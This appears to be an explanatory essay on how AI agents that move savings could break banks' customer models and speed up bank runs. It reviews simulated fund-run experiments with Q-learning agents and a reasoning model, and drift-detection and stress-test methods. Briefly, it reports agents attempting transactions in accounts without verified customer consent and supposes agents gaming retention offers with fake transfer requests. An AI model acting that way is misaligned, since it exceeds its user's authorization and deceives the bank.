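Banks, insurers and fund managers have learned how customers behave mostly from people who seldom compare rates and put off moving their money even when they know they could earn more elsewhere. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user with little supervision, could compare rates every day and transfer the money immediately.

In a simple model, a customer moves her savings when a year's gain exceeds c, the amount she would pay to avoid the trouble of moving:

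balance × (rate elsewhere − rate here) > c

A customer with $10,000 gains $320 in a year by moving it to an account that pays 3.2 percentage points more. If the smallest gain she would move for, c, is $400, she stays. If an AI agent cuts c to $5, she leaves for any gap in rates above 0.05 points. The bank's records contain her balance and both rates but not c, so the same record now implies different behaviour, which is concept drift. People differ a lot in how much trouble they will take, so a model trained on their past behaviour learns that exits rise gradually with the gap. If c falls close to zero for many customers, they will all leave at about the same small gap.

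Other inputs would also stop being reliable signs that a customer is about to leave. An agent that checks a balance every morning makes a contented customer look like a worried one. A customer who hands the decision to an agent may leave without ringing the bank or downloading old statements.

### From a signal to a transfer

To move money, an agent has to notice a reason to move it, decide what to do, get authorization and make the transfer. Agents can already do the first two. Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, has connected Meta's personal agent, Muse, to more than 12,000 American financial institutions and apps, according to World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了*. Users can have Muse look at their balances, transactions, investments and mortgages.

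An AI agent can decide when to move a customer's money by following a fixed rule. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes a hypothetical customer who tells an assistant to keep $1,000 in her current account, move anything above that to savings, and top the account up if it drops below $500. Following such an instruction takes little intelligence and is much easier than judging from the news whether a bank is about to fail.

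Businesses and households differ most today in authorization. The Miami Herald reports that Meow, a San Francisco start-up, launched a service in April 2026 that lets an agent open a business bank account and send payments. Meow says of its own product, in *Is 'Agentic Banking' Just a Buzzword?*, that an agent can send a bank transfer on its own up to a preset limit and that a person must approve anything larger.

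There is less evidence about households. BTC-Echo's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* describes Muse as already moving users' money, but World Journal notes that Plaid's announcement doesn't mention transfers between accounts. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that large banks were finding agents that attempted transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks couldn't tell whether the agents were genuine or whether the customers had agreed. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) adds that he didn't name the banks or say how many incidents there were.

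The speed of the final transfer depends more on the payment system than on the agent. In the United States, ordinary bank transfers go through the ACH system in batches, while wires usually arrive the same day.

Many people already ask AI about money, but far fewer can let it act for them. In a July 2026 J.D. Power survey of 4,000 American adults, about 40% had asked AI for personal finance advice, according to World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利 經濟學家：恐引爆銀行擠兌潮*. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group report in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. By contrast, BTC-Echo reports that about 69,000 agents were recently active on x402, a standard that lets agents make payments themselves.

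### A slow loss of cheap deposits

On 27 September 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo Global Management, argued in the essay "Is an agentic bank run coming?" that banks could lose much of the low-interest deposits they lend out if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash. He argued that this would have consequences for the whole financial system. American current accounts pay 0.1% on average, while Slok listed 11 online banks and financial-technology companies that paid between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the average rate and $330 to $500 at the companies he listed.

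This would be a response to a common shock rather than a run, because a customer whose agent finds 4% elsewhere gains by leaving regardless of what other customers do.

The amounts could still be very large. American households held $5.4 trillion in current accounts and cash in mid-2026, according to World Journal. Paying 3.3% instead of 0.1% on a quarter of that would cost banks about $43 billion more a year. But the money would not necessarily leave the banking system. SoFi, which pays 4.5% in Slok's list, owns a bank that had $46.8 billion of deposits in June, so money moved there from a large bank would remain a bank deposit but cost more in interest.

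The newsletter article *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* describes a Chinese precedent, Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund that people could buy with one tap in an app they already had. Chinese savers knew before 2013 that they could earn more than their banks paid, but many moved their money only when it became this easy. Around a third or more of the population came to use the fund, and banks' margins came under pressure.

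Bank of America analyst Ebrahim Poonawala calls the movement of spare cash to better-paying accounts a real threat to banks' interest margins, according to Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty*. But Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar* reports that the bank's analysts also expect banks to build their own AI tools, which would reduce the danger. A bank's own agent could move a customer's idle cash into that bank's savings account. This would protect the bank's liquidity better than its profits, as when customers switched accounts after 2022.

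A bank can detect a slow loss of deposits while it is happening. Suppose 2% of customers at the invented bank with €72 billion in current accounts start using an agent each month, and each agent moves half of its user's balance elsewhere. The bank would lose €720 million a month, or €8.6 billion in a year. A model trained on earlier years would not predict the start of this loss, but the trend would become clearer with each month's records.

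The loss is gradual only because customers adopt agents gradually. Muse users have already connected their accounts, so if a software update added transfers, they could all start using that feature in the same week.

### Whether agents could cause a sudden run

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Barr warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs. An agent could detect a better yield or a sign of instability and move a customer's money at once. If many customers used similar agents, Infobae reports him saying, runs could unfold in minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could step in. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for the Federal Reserve Board.

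CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* covers both the speech and the central bank's latest stability report, in which 87% of the people surveyed named AI as a risk. They were worried about cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the figure is not evidence that they expect runs by AI agents.

The economist Simon Johnson went further than Barr. He told a congressional subcommittee that deposits would leave within seconds once AI detected a weakness, though he called the exact effects uncertain, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. Agents can decide within seconds, but the payments may take longer. Silicon Valley Bank's well-connected corporate customers ran on the bank within a day without agents, so agents would mainly speed up slower depositors.

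Other experts told the trade newspaper *American Banker* that such runs are unlikely because of technical hurdles and customers' inertia. Both objections are strong for now, since most households have no agent that can make transfers. Inertia will matter less over time, because it delays the choice to use an agent but has little effect on withdrawals afterwards. It could even make runs more likely if many customers leave their agents on the same default settings.

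Authorization is a more lasting obstacle. Barr wants banks to verify the customer's consent for each specific action, along with strict authentication and technical limits on what an agent can do. Requiring customers to confirm every transfer limits the speed of a run to how quickly they respond, but letting them approve a standing instruction once removes that limit.

The banks most exposed to agents that chase rates may be those paying the highest rates, rather than the low-rate banks Slok had in mind. A low-rate bank would already have lost its idle balances, leaving only money for bills. The savings that agents had moved would sit at whichever bank paid the most, and would leave as soon as a rival paid slightly more. A bank that attracts deposits this way might have grown quickly and have only a few good years of records, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

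Agents could also make deposits safer. An agent managing $600,000 could divide it among three banks so that deposit insurance covered all of it, and its user would have little reason to join a run on any of them.

### The *Ex Machina* fund game

The most detailed experiment on this question is in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. It replaces the human investors in a standard model of investment fund redemptions with two kinds of AI.

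The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose at the same time whether to redeem or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Anyone who redeems gets 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that 1, so if W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

[(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)] × 2θ

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's prospects are. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 investors do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77). In between, an investor does best by doing what everyone else does.

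In a second version, θ is the probability that the fund succeeds, and investors who stay get nothing if it defaults. The average payoff is the same, so default risk shouldn't matter to an investor who cares only about the average payoff.

### Q-learning agents redeem together

Q-learning is a method of learning by trial and error. The agent doesn't know the rules of the game. For each level of θ it keeps an estimate of what redeeming pays and what staying pays, and after each attempt it updates the estimate for the action it took:

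new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Each agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. Anand and colleagues trained the agents 25 times, for 500,000 episodes each time.

Without default risk, all 30 agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. An investor would switch at the same point if she expected each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. The agents were only slightly too cautious, since everyone would have been better off staying whenever θ was 0.5 or higher.

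With default risk, the agents redeemed together until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying is always better. Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. If θ is 0.8, an agent may correctly learn that staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default then cuts its estimate by a tenth, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but the agents play a great many episodes. After such a run, the agent redeems and hardly ever tries staying again, so it never finds out that its estimate is too low.

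Further tests support this explanation. When θ was 0.8, the agents first learned to stay, then drifted back to redeeming. Agents that gave less weight to the latest payoff drifted back later, and the slowest learners were still staying when the simulation ended. When a default paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2. When the fund could run out of money, so that some redeemers also got nothing, the switching point rose to about 0.95.

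### Language models disagree

For the second kind of investor, Anand and colleagues used R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each of the 30 investors was a separate request to the model, with a prompt containing the payoff formula and all the numbers. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero and ran three rounds. The model did not learn between rounds.

As the theory predicts, all the model's agents redeemed when prospects were poor and stayed when they were good. In between, only some redeemed, and redemptions fell as prospects (θ) improved. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model compared average payoffs.

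R1 writes out its reasoning, so Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the texts by what R1 assumed about other investors. In some texts, R1 assumed that the others would aim for the best joint outcome, and it stayed. In others, it assumed that they would play safe or were equally likely to stay or redeem, or it planned for the worst case, and it redeemed. Its arithmetic was nearly always right. For example, when θ was 0.6, it correctly calculated the break-even point as 20 redemptions. Identical copies given the same instructions disagreed because the game has no single correct answer in that range, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change R1's reasoning.

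Giving each investor a slightly different private estimate of θ removed the disagreement. In every text that the researchers classified in this test, the investor assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff. The theoretical cutoff is about 0.57, and on average the results followed it closely. In the round that the paper describes in detail, with θ at 0.55 and estimates off by up to 0.05, 16 of the 30 investors redeemed, fewer than the 21 or 22 that the theoretical cutoff implies. When Q-learning agents had estimates this noisy, they redeemed more often than theory predicts, but some did not redeem.

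### How far the results carry over to customers

The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same team, extends the findings to bank runs, since depositors also have to guess what others will do. The incentives are similar, but the behaviour most like a run came from Q-learning agents, and households are more likely to use language models. An assistant can't practise hundreds of thousands of times with its user's savings, as the Q-learning agents did in simulation. The Q-learning result is more relevant to professional investors, because reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, is common in automated trading.

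The language-model result offers limited reassurance because the prompt gave every investor the true θ, so they disagreed about what the others would do but not about the fund's condition. A real agent would have to work out a bank's condition from news and social media. The experiment suggests that all the agents would redeem if a false report convinced them that θ was 0.45.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found similar evidence in a simulated market, where it replaced some algorithmic traders with language models of varying ability. When the models relied on the same misleading information, prices were less stable than with traders who acted on no information. More capable models acted more alike, so they could add more risk. The study simulated market trading, so its findings may not apply to bank withdrawals.

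The prompt's wording also mattered, and fewer investors redeemed when Anand and colleagues removed every mention of funds and money. They suspect financial language makes the model more cautious. An app developer who writes one set of instructions for millions of users could therefore shift all their decisions at once by rewording it, and the bank would have no record of the change.

Nobody seems to have repeated *Ex Machina* with the same game, but *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading language models in related experiments on bank runs, the renewal of short-term loans and crowdfunding. Coordination failed across models, so the problem isn't limited to R1. Measures to stabilise the group worked if enough agents committed themselves before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals, but the same measure helped some models much more than others. A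 bank therefore couldn't assume that a result for one company's agent would hold for another's.

In both studies, software makes the decision itself. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Kazinnik, one of the *Ex Machina* team, instead used language models to simulate human depositors who see a viral post about their bank. She fitted no new decision-maker into the bank run, but compared the models' answers with those of real people. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, also simulate depositors with language models and include limits on how many withdrawals a bank can process. These simulations may help predict how people behave in a run, but an agent with a standing instruction to seek the best rate won't necessarily behave like a person.

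### When the bank's model and the agents react to each other

An agent could exploit a bank's retention offers by requesting a transfer, waiting for a better rate and then cancelling. If many agents did this, the bank's next model, trained on those requests, would predict that most customers who ask to leave will stay, and it would underestimate withdrawals when customers really left.

The economist Markus Brunnermeier described a similar contest between agents and central banks in August 2026. In Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026), he expects AI to predict what policymakers will do before they know themselves, and sees a case for central banks to be less open. A commercial bank would be easier to study, because agents could test its pricing rule thousands of times a day. Brunnermeier's paper presents a scenario with few equations and does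 not measure how agents behave.

The bank's reaction can also change the next outflow. Suppose it expects each outflow to repeat and raises its savings rate in proportion. Then

next outflow = 6% + g × last outflow

where g combines how strongly the bank reacts with how strongly customers respond. If customers only want a better return, the higher rate keeps some of them, and g is negative. If they take it as a sign that the bank is short of cash, g is positive. The table starts with an outflow of 6% of the original deposits and compares people with agents that respond ten times as strongly to the same pricing rule.

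| Customers and their response | g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, attracted by the rate | −0.12 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Agents, attracted by the rate | −1.2 | 6.0% | −1.2% | 7.4% | −2.9% |
| People, alarmed by the rate | 0.12 | 6.0% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Agents, alarmed by the rate | 1.2 | 6.0% | 13.2% | 21.8% | 32.2% |

(A negative outflow means that money comes in.)

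When people move the money, the outflow settles almost at once. When agents move it and a higher rate attracts them, the bank overreacts each time, and money flows in and out in widening swings. When the higher rate alarms the agents instead, the bank has lost nearly three-quarters of its deposits after four rounds, partly because of its own attempts to keep them.

Retraining on these rounds might not help. In the second row, the records would show that a large outflow leads to an inflow, which is true only while the bank keeps the same pricing rule. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes the same difficulty in markets, where each agent's learning changes conditions for the others. When people make the decisions, a round might take weeks, and a manager can change the rule between rounds. If the bank's pricing is automatic too, a round could take only minutes.

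## Detecting the change and limiting the damage

A company that can't forecast a crisis may still notice quickly that its model has stopped working. The model's inputs and predictions are available every day, but they can look normal while customers' behaviour changes. Outcomes reveal the change directly, although some take a year to arrive.

### Monitoring the inputs

Lenders often monitor their models with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts customers into bands by predicted risk and compares each band's share of customers now with its share in the training data:

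PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a bank sorts its depositors into three bands, and customers drift towards the riskiest one.

| Band | Predicted exit rate | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1% | 50% | 30% | −0.2 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Medium risk | 3% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.139 |

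The contributions add up to about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.25 means a major shift, so the bank would probably investigate a total this close to 0.25.

The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the share of customers in each band has changed, so it can rise while the model is still accurate. Suppose customers move into bands with higher exit rates, but the rate within each band is still what the model predicts. The overall exit rate rises from 3.4% to 5.2%, and the model forecasts that rise. This is covariate shift. Now suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the exit rate triples in every band. The overall rate rises to 10.2% while the model still forecasts 3.4%. The PSI is exactly zero because its formula doesn't include outcomes.

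The population stability index (PSI) is still useful for spotting a broken data feed or new kinds of customers who are rare in the training data. But its usual thresholds mean little without the sample size. With three bands and 50 customers in each sample, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.25 about 4% of the time. With 100,000 customers in each, even a PSI of 0.01 is far more than chance could explain.

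### Getting more from late outcomes

To detect concept drift, a company has to compare predictions with outcomes. A lender that counts defaults within 12 months won't have complete results for its March borrowers until the following March. It learns of early defaults sooner, but it can't simply average the outcomes it has so far, because after two months nearly every known outcome is a default. A borrower's first missed payment is usually a faster signal, but in 2020 payment deferrals kept many missed payments off borrowers' records.

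Monitoring errors can also miss a change in the link because the error rate can stay the same. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers belong to group A, where 2% default, and half to group B, where 8% do. The model predicts both rates correctly. Nobody's probability of default is above 50%, so it classifies everyone as a good borrower and is wrong 5% of the time. If the default rate then rises to 6% in group A and falls to 4% in group B, the model is still wrong 5% of the time.

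Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor a quantity that does move in such cases. A score vector (no relation to a credit score) has one entry for each of the model's weights. In a logit, the entry for input x is

(y − π) × x

where y is the outcome and π the predicted probability. Fitting the model makes each entry average zero over the training data. If the link changes, at least one average will usually move away from zero. In the example, let x be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The average was zero and is now 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.08) = −0.02.

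Single customers' scores are very noisy, so Zhang and colleagues smooth them. Each new score vector s updates a running average z:

new z = λs + (1 − λ) × old z

With λ at 0.001, the averages mainly reflect roughly the last 1,000 customers. The method combines the averages into one number, T², which is large when any of them is far from its normal level relative to its usual variation. It raises an alarm when T² exceeds a limit set in a calm period.

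They tried this on 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company, of whom 1.8% defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005, set the limit with data from 2006, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. For the logistic regression, T² gave a steady alarm from about March 2007. A chart of classification errors did not do so until January 2008, about when the long fall in American share prices began.

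Ten months is a large advantage, but the alarm may have had little to do with the coming crisis. One of the weights that had clearly drifted was on a credit score from the company's previous model. Zhang and colleagues explain that this score came from even older data, so it deserved less weight as it aged, with or without a crisis. The intercept had drifted too, which could reflect worsening credit or something more ordinary. In another test, the same charts showed clear drift in hourly bicycle rentals in Washington between 2010 and 2017, when the main change was that the rental scheme had grown. A steady alarm is therefore a good reason to refit a model, but it doesn't reliably show that a crisis is coming.

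Zhang and colleagues don't report how many false alarms occurred on the credit-card data. In simulations, they adjusted all the methods to typically run equally long before a false alarm, and the score method detected real changes faster in every example, often much faster. On the card data, however, the limit depends on a single calm year, 2006. Because the running average covers about a week, that year provides only around 50 independent readings, too few to establish how often T² would exceed the limit in normal conditions.

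A change in the mix of customers can also raise T², even if the link is unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues recommend charting the individual entries as well. The way they dated outcomes could cause a false alarm too. They dated each default to the day it happened and each non-default to nine months after the account opened. If the company suddenly doubled its number of new accounts, defaults from the larger group would start to arrive months before its non-defaults, and the default rate would appear to rise.

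The basic method also needs a model whose predictions change smoothly with its weights. This excludes boosted trees, which belong to the family of models that European banks mainly use when they score borrowers with AI. Zhang and colleagues discuss an extension to trees in a supplement.

### Finding the cause of a decline

After an alarm, the bank still has to work out what to repair. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed order of checks for credit models. Wang, who validates models at Citigroup, writes that such diagnosis often depends on the judgement of whoever does it.

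The method starts from a fall in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a model's scores separate defaulters from other borrowers. The KS is the largest gap, across all scores, between the share of defaulters below a score and the share of other borrowers below it. It is 1 if the model separates the groups perfectly and close to 0 if it barely separates them.

The analyst first resamples the data many times to check that the fall in KS is larger than chance would explain and clearly beyond the bank's limit, for example 20%. Next, she reweights the old customers so that their mix of products matches today's, and recalculates the old KS. If most of the fall disappears, the bank's business has changed and the model may be fine. If not, she reweights again to match all the model's inputs, which tests for covariate shift. Wang treats any large fall that remains as a problem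 with the model, such as a changed link between the inputs and the outcome, or a missing variable.

The evidence comes from simulations in which Wang knew the cause. In one, the shares of two products changed from 70/30 to 30/70, and the KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, even though the model worked as well as before on each product. Reweighting explained nearly all of the fall. The table shows two tests of the step that checks for covariate shift.

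| Simulated cause | Old KS | New KS | Old KS after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a high-risk group rises from 35% to 75% | 51.3% | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Inputs unchanged, model separates borrowers less well | 74.6% | 27.3% | 75.4% |

The reweighted figure matches the new KS in the first case and the old KS in the second, as it should. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old records from new ones. In the second case, Wang made the inputs identical in both periods, so the classifier's AUC should have been near 0.5, but it was 0.644. The classifier may have overfitted, which could distort the weights with messier data.

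The order of the checks also matters because the analyst stops as soon as the remaining fall is within the limit. A real deterioration of up to 20% could go unexamined if a change in products explained the rest of the fall.

This method covers only falls in the KS, which is a bigger problem for a bank worried about a mass withdrawal, because the KS, like the AUC, can rise in a crisis. At the invented bank with 1,000 depositors, it rises from about 0.61 to 1, so the diagnosis would never start.

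Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, compare an old model with a new one to find out which borrowers became riskier. They used mortgages from Fannie Mae, an American company that buys home loans from lenders, to train one XGBoost model on loans from the second quarter of 2006 and another on loans from the second quarter of 2010. They scored the 2010 borrowers with both models, then fitted 15 simple rules and an intercept to the difference. Adding these corrections to the 2006 model brought it close to the 2010 model.

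The strongest rule concerns borrowers with a credit score below 706. Their default rate fell from 6.36% in the 2006 data to 2.77% in the 2010 data, but lenders had tightened their standards in the meantime, and those who still got a loan had better records in other respects. The 2006 model takes these improvements into account and predicts a default rate of 2.4% for the 2010 borrowers. If that model was right about 2006, the change in the mix of borrowers cut the default rate by almost four percentage points, but the same kind of borrower became about 15% more likely to default, which raised the rate by 0.37 points.

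The rules are easy to read, and a lender could use them to decide where to tighten its lending. But the lender can write them only after training a model on the new data, so they can't provide an early warning. Lesnik and Schäfer don't state how long they followed each loan. If the 2006 data include defaults from several years after the loans began, the "pre-crisis" model was trained partly on data from the crisis. Both work with Stratyfy, a company that sells this kind of rule-based model, and nobody seems to have repeated the test independently.

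### Retraining and recalibration

Retraining a model on recent records is the obvious remedy, but it requires outcomes from the new conditions, and those conditions have to last until the company uses the new model. A supermarket gets outcomes every evening, so its main problem is deciding how much history to include in the training window. A lender whose borrowers can take nine months to default wouldn't have complete results for anyone who joined in the past nine months, even if it retrained daily. A two-day bank run is over before the bank can collect outcomes, retrain its model and put it to use.

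A company that has seen only a few new outcomes can adjust the model's intercept and leave the other weights alone. Like the base-rate correction described earlier, this multiplies every customer's odds of leaving by the same factor. In the three-band example, if 10.2% of customers left instead of 3.4%, the factor is about 3.5 and the predicted exit rates become 3.4%, 9.8% and 28%.

Suppose, however, that all the extra leavers came from the low-risk band, which contains the customers with large uninsured balances, and that 14.6% of that band left. The treasurer now has the right number of leavers, but the amount of cash will still be too low if those leavers had more money than the rest. The retention team will ring customers in the high-risk band, whose behaviour hasn't changed.

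### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models. If each of M models has errors with variance σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the average forecast has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Averaging the predictions of five models cuts the error variance by 64% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8% if the correlation is 0.9. In a crisis, when the company most needs the ensemble, models trained on the same calm years tend to err in the same direction, so averaging them helps least.

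It would be better to include a model built for a crisis. Suppose one model always forecasts that 4% of customers will leave in a quarter, the crisis model always forecasts 15%, and the company weights them by past accuracy. Each calm quarter halves the crisis model's weight relative to the other's, and each crisis quarter multiplies that relative weight by eight. The models start with equal weights, and ten calm quarters follow. The table shows the combined forecast with and without a rule that each model keeps a weight of at least 5%.

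| Forecast made after | No minimum weight | Minimum weight of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten calm quarters | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| One crisis quarter | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Two crisis quarters | 4.6% | 12.5% |
| Three crisis quarters | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| Four crisis quarters | 12.8% | 14.5% |

Without the minimum, the crisis model has almost no weight by the time the company needs it. Keeping the minimum lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point in calm quarters. But neither version forecasts the first crisis quarter, and the company must first obtain a crisis model.

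### Simulated crises and pretrained models

A company without crisis records can train its model on simulated ones, but a wrong assumption in the simulation can make the forecast worse. The hypothetical life insurer's boosted trees forecast surrenders of €200 million when market rates rose above the guarantee, because their training data included no such rates. The insurer could add simulated policies with market rates two points above the guarantee and an assumed surrender rate of 30%. The trees would then forecast €1.5 billion. If 15% of customers actually surrender, the total is €750 million, so the new forecast is €750 million too high, whereas the original was €550 million too low.

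The new error, expecting too many surrenders, is the safer one when an insurer decides how much cash to hold, but when it sets prices, the same error may lead it to charge too much or turn away good business. In both cases, as in the simulations of German insurers, the size of customers' response remains an assumption.

Mixing many simulated crises doesn't solve this. A model trained on equal numbers of policies with surrender rates of 5%, 15% and 30% will forecast about 17%, which hides how far apart the assumptions were. The insurer would learn more by running the three scenarios separately.

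Lesnik and Schäfer suggest adding their correction rules to a current model to simulate the effect of another crisis like 2008. This has the advantage of using measured responses, but it assumes that the next crisis will affect the same borrowers. That is doubtful given how differently recessions and rises in interest rates affect life-insurance customers.

Another option is a pretrained forecasting model, such as Amazon's Chronos or Google's TimesFM. These neural networks were trained on large collections of time series from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. They may have learned from crises elsewhere how demand tends to spike and recover, even if the retailer using them has never had such a spike. Published tests of these models across several crises are hard to find, and fair tests are hard to design because the crisis must have begun after the model's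 training data end. TimesFM's training data include web searches and Wikipedia traffic from 2020, for example, so a good forecast for spring 2020 might partly reflect memorised data. The mixed results for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, are a reason to wait for fair tests before relying on these models.

### Intervals that widen after errors

A company can also ask its model for a range instead of a single figure, and widen the range whenever the model does badly. The best-known method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. To get a 90% interval, the method starts with the size of error that the model exceeded in 10% of past periods, and adds and subtracts that amount from the forecast. After each period it changes the 10%, called α:

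new α = old α + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how quickly α adjusts. With γ at 0.05, one miss lowers α from 10% to 5.5%, so the next interval uses a larger past error. A second miss in a row lowers it to 1%. A third lowers it below zero, and the method then gives an infinitely wide interval.

Suppose the exit rate has been close to 4% for years and the model's error has never exceeded one percentage point. When the rate jumps to 15%, the interval can reach only one point on either side of the forecast until the third miss, because it has no larger errors to draw on. It is then infinite for seven periods. A treasurer can't use either interval, but she can at least tell from the infinite one that the model's record is no longer a guide.

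The method has a mathematical guarantee that holds however customers behave. With these settings, the share of misses over T periods differs from 10% by at most 19/T. For a supermarket with 1,000 daily forecasts, that limit is 1.9 percentage points. For a bank with 40 quarterly forecasts, it is 47.5 points, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. Like retraining, the method works best where outcomes arrive quickly and often.

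### Overlays and simple rules

An overlay, a human adjustment to a model's output, needs no new data. If a committee sees a rival bank failing, it can triple the withdrawal forecast the same day. People can use information that no model has as an input, such as a rumour or a government's promise.

An overlay, which is a manual adjustment to a model's forecast, also lets a committee choose whatever number is convenient, as Silicon Valley Bank appears to have done when it assumed a longer life for its deposits. A bank can make this harder by recording the reason for each overlay, giving it an end date, and later comparing the forecasts with and without it. The end date also prevents double counting. Suppose the model forecasts 4% and the overlay triples that to 12%. After the model is retrained on the crisis, it forecasts 11%, and if nobody has removed the overlay, the bank triples that too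 and prepares for 33%.

A more drastic step is to switch the model off and use a simple rule. A retailer might order what it sold last week, and a lender might send all unusual applications to a human. The company has to choose the rule, practise using it and set a trigger for the switch beforehand. A rule based on the same calm years as the model will have the same weakness.

The trigger will mostly go off for nothing because crises are rare. If 2% of quarters bring a crisis, and a drift alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off in 5% of calm quarters, then the chance that an alarm means a crisis is

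(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Switching is still worthwhile if the loss it avoids in a crisis is more than about 2.7 times the cost of a needless switch. Sending loan applications to a human for a few weeks could easily meet that condition. Stopping all lending might not, and if many banks' alarms went off together, borrowers would have nowhere else to get a loan.

### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

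All these remedies are meant to improve the forecast or replace it with a safer one. A stress test instead checks whether the company would survive a given outcome. Insurers' 40% mass-lapse shock is an example. Someone still has to choose the outcome, and anyone who wants to pass the test has a motive to choose a mild one.

A reverse stress test starts from the company's failure and works back to the outflow that would cause it. The invented bank with €90 billion of deposits and €10 billion of equity has €9 billion in cash, €25 billion in bonds with a duration of four years, and €66 billion in loans that it can't sell quickly. Regulators will step in if its equity falls below €7 billion. The bank records the bonds at cost, so it takes a loss on them only when it sells them.

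Before interest rates rise, the bank can sell every bond at full price. Its breaking point is an outflow of €34 billion, or 38% of deposits. Then rates rise by four percentage points and the bonds lose 16% of their value. Selling them all would mean a loss of €4 billion, but the bank can afford to lose only €3 billion. It can therefore sell bonds with a book value of at most €18.75 billion, for which it gets €15.75 billion. Together with the cash, that covers an outflow of €24.75 billion, or 27.5% of deposits.

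The breaking point has moved by more than ten percentage points, and the calculation contains no assumption about depositors. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew about 25% of its deposits on its last full day. The invented bank would just survive that if it could sell €13.5 billion of bonds the same day. If AI agents moved the money in minutes, the bank could pay out only its cash, and the breaking point would be 10%.

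Managers still have to judge whether such an outflow could happen, because a reverse stress test doesn't give its probability. But the test makes the question more concrete. They can count how many of the largest depositors together hold 27.5% of the money, and find out whether those depositors know one another. The result would be much more worrying if the money belonged to a hundred companies with the same investors than if it belonged to two million households.

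The test can also go wrong on the asset side. The €15.75 billion figure depends on the bank being able to sell at the market price, which may not be possible if other banks are selling too. And once the bank announces a loss on its bonds, more depositors may leave.

Protecting against a larger outflow costs money every year. The invented bank would need another €11.25 billion in cash to survive an outflow of 40%. If loans earn one percentage point more than cash, the bank gives up about €113 million a year, or 1.1% of its equity. Suppose a failure would cost the owners all €10 billion of their equity. Counting only that loss, the extra cash is worth holding only if it lowers the yearly chance of failure by more than 1.1 percentage points.

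Many banks would reasonably conclude that holding more cash isn't worthwhile for their owners. But deposit insurers, borrowers and other banks also lose when a bank fails, so a bank that considers only its owners will hold too little. This is the main argument for letting regulators set a minimum.

### Model-risk rules in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when clients or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may need an overlay, an adjustment or a new model. Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before it has finished checking it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. This would apply to a bank that retrains a model during a crisis.

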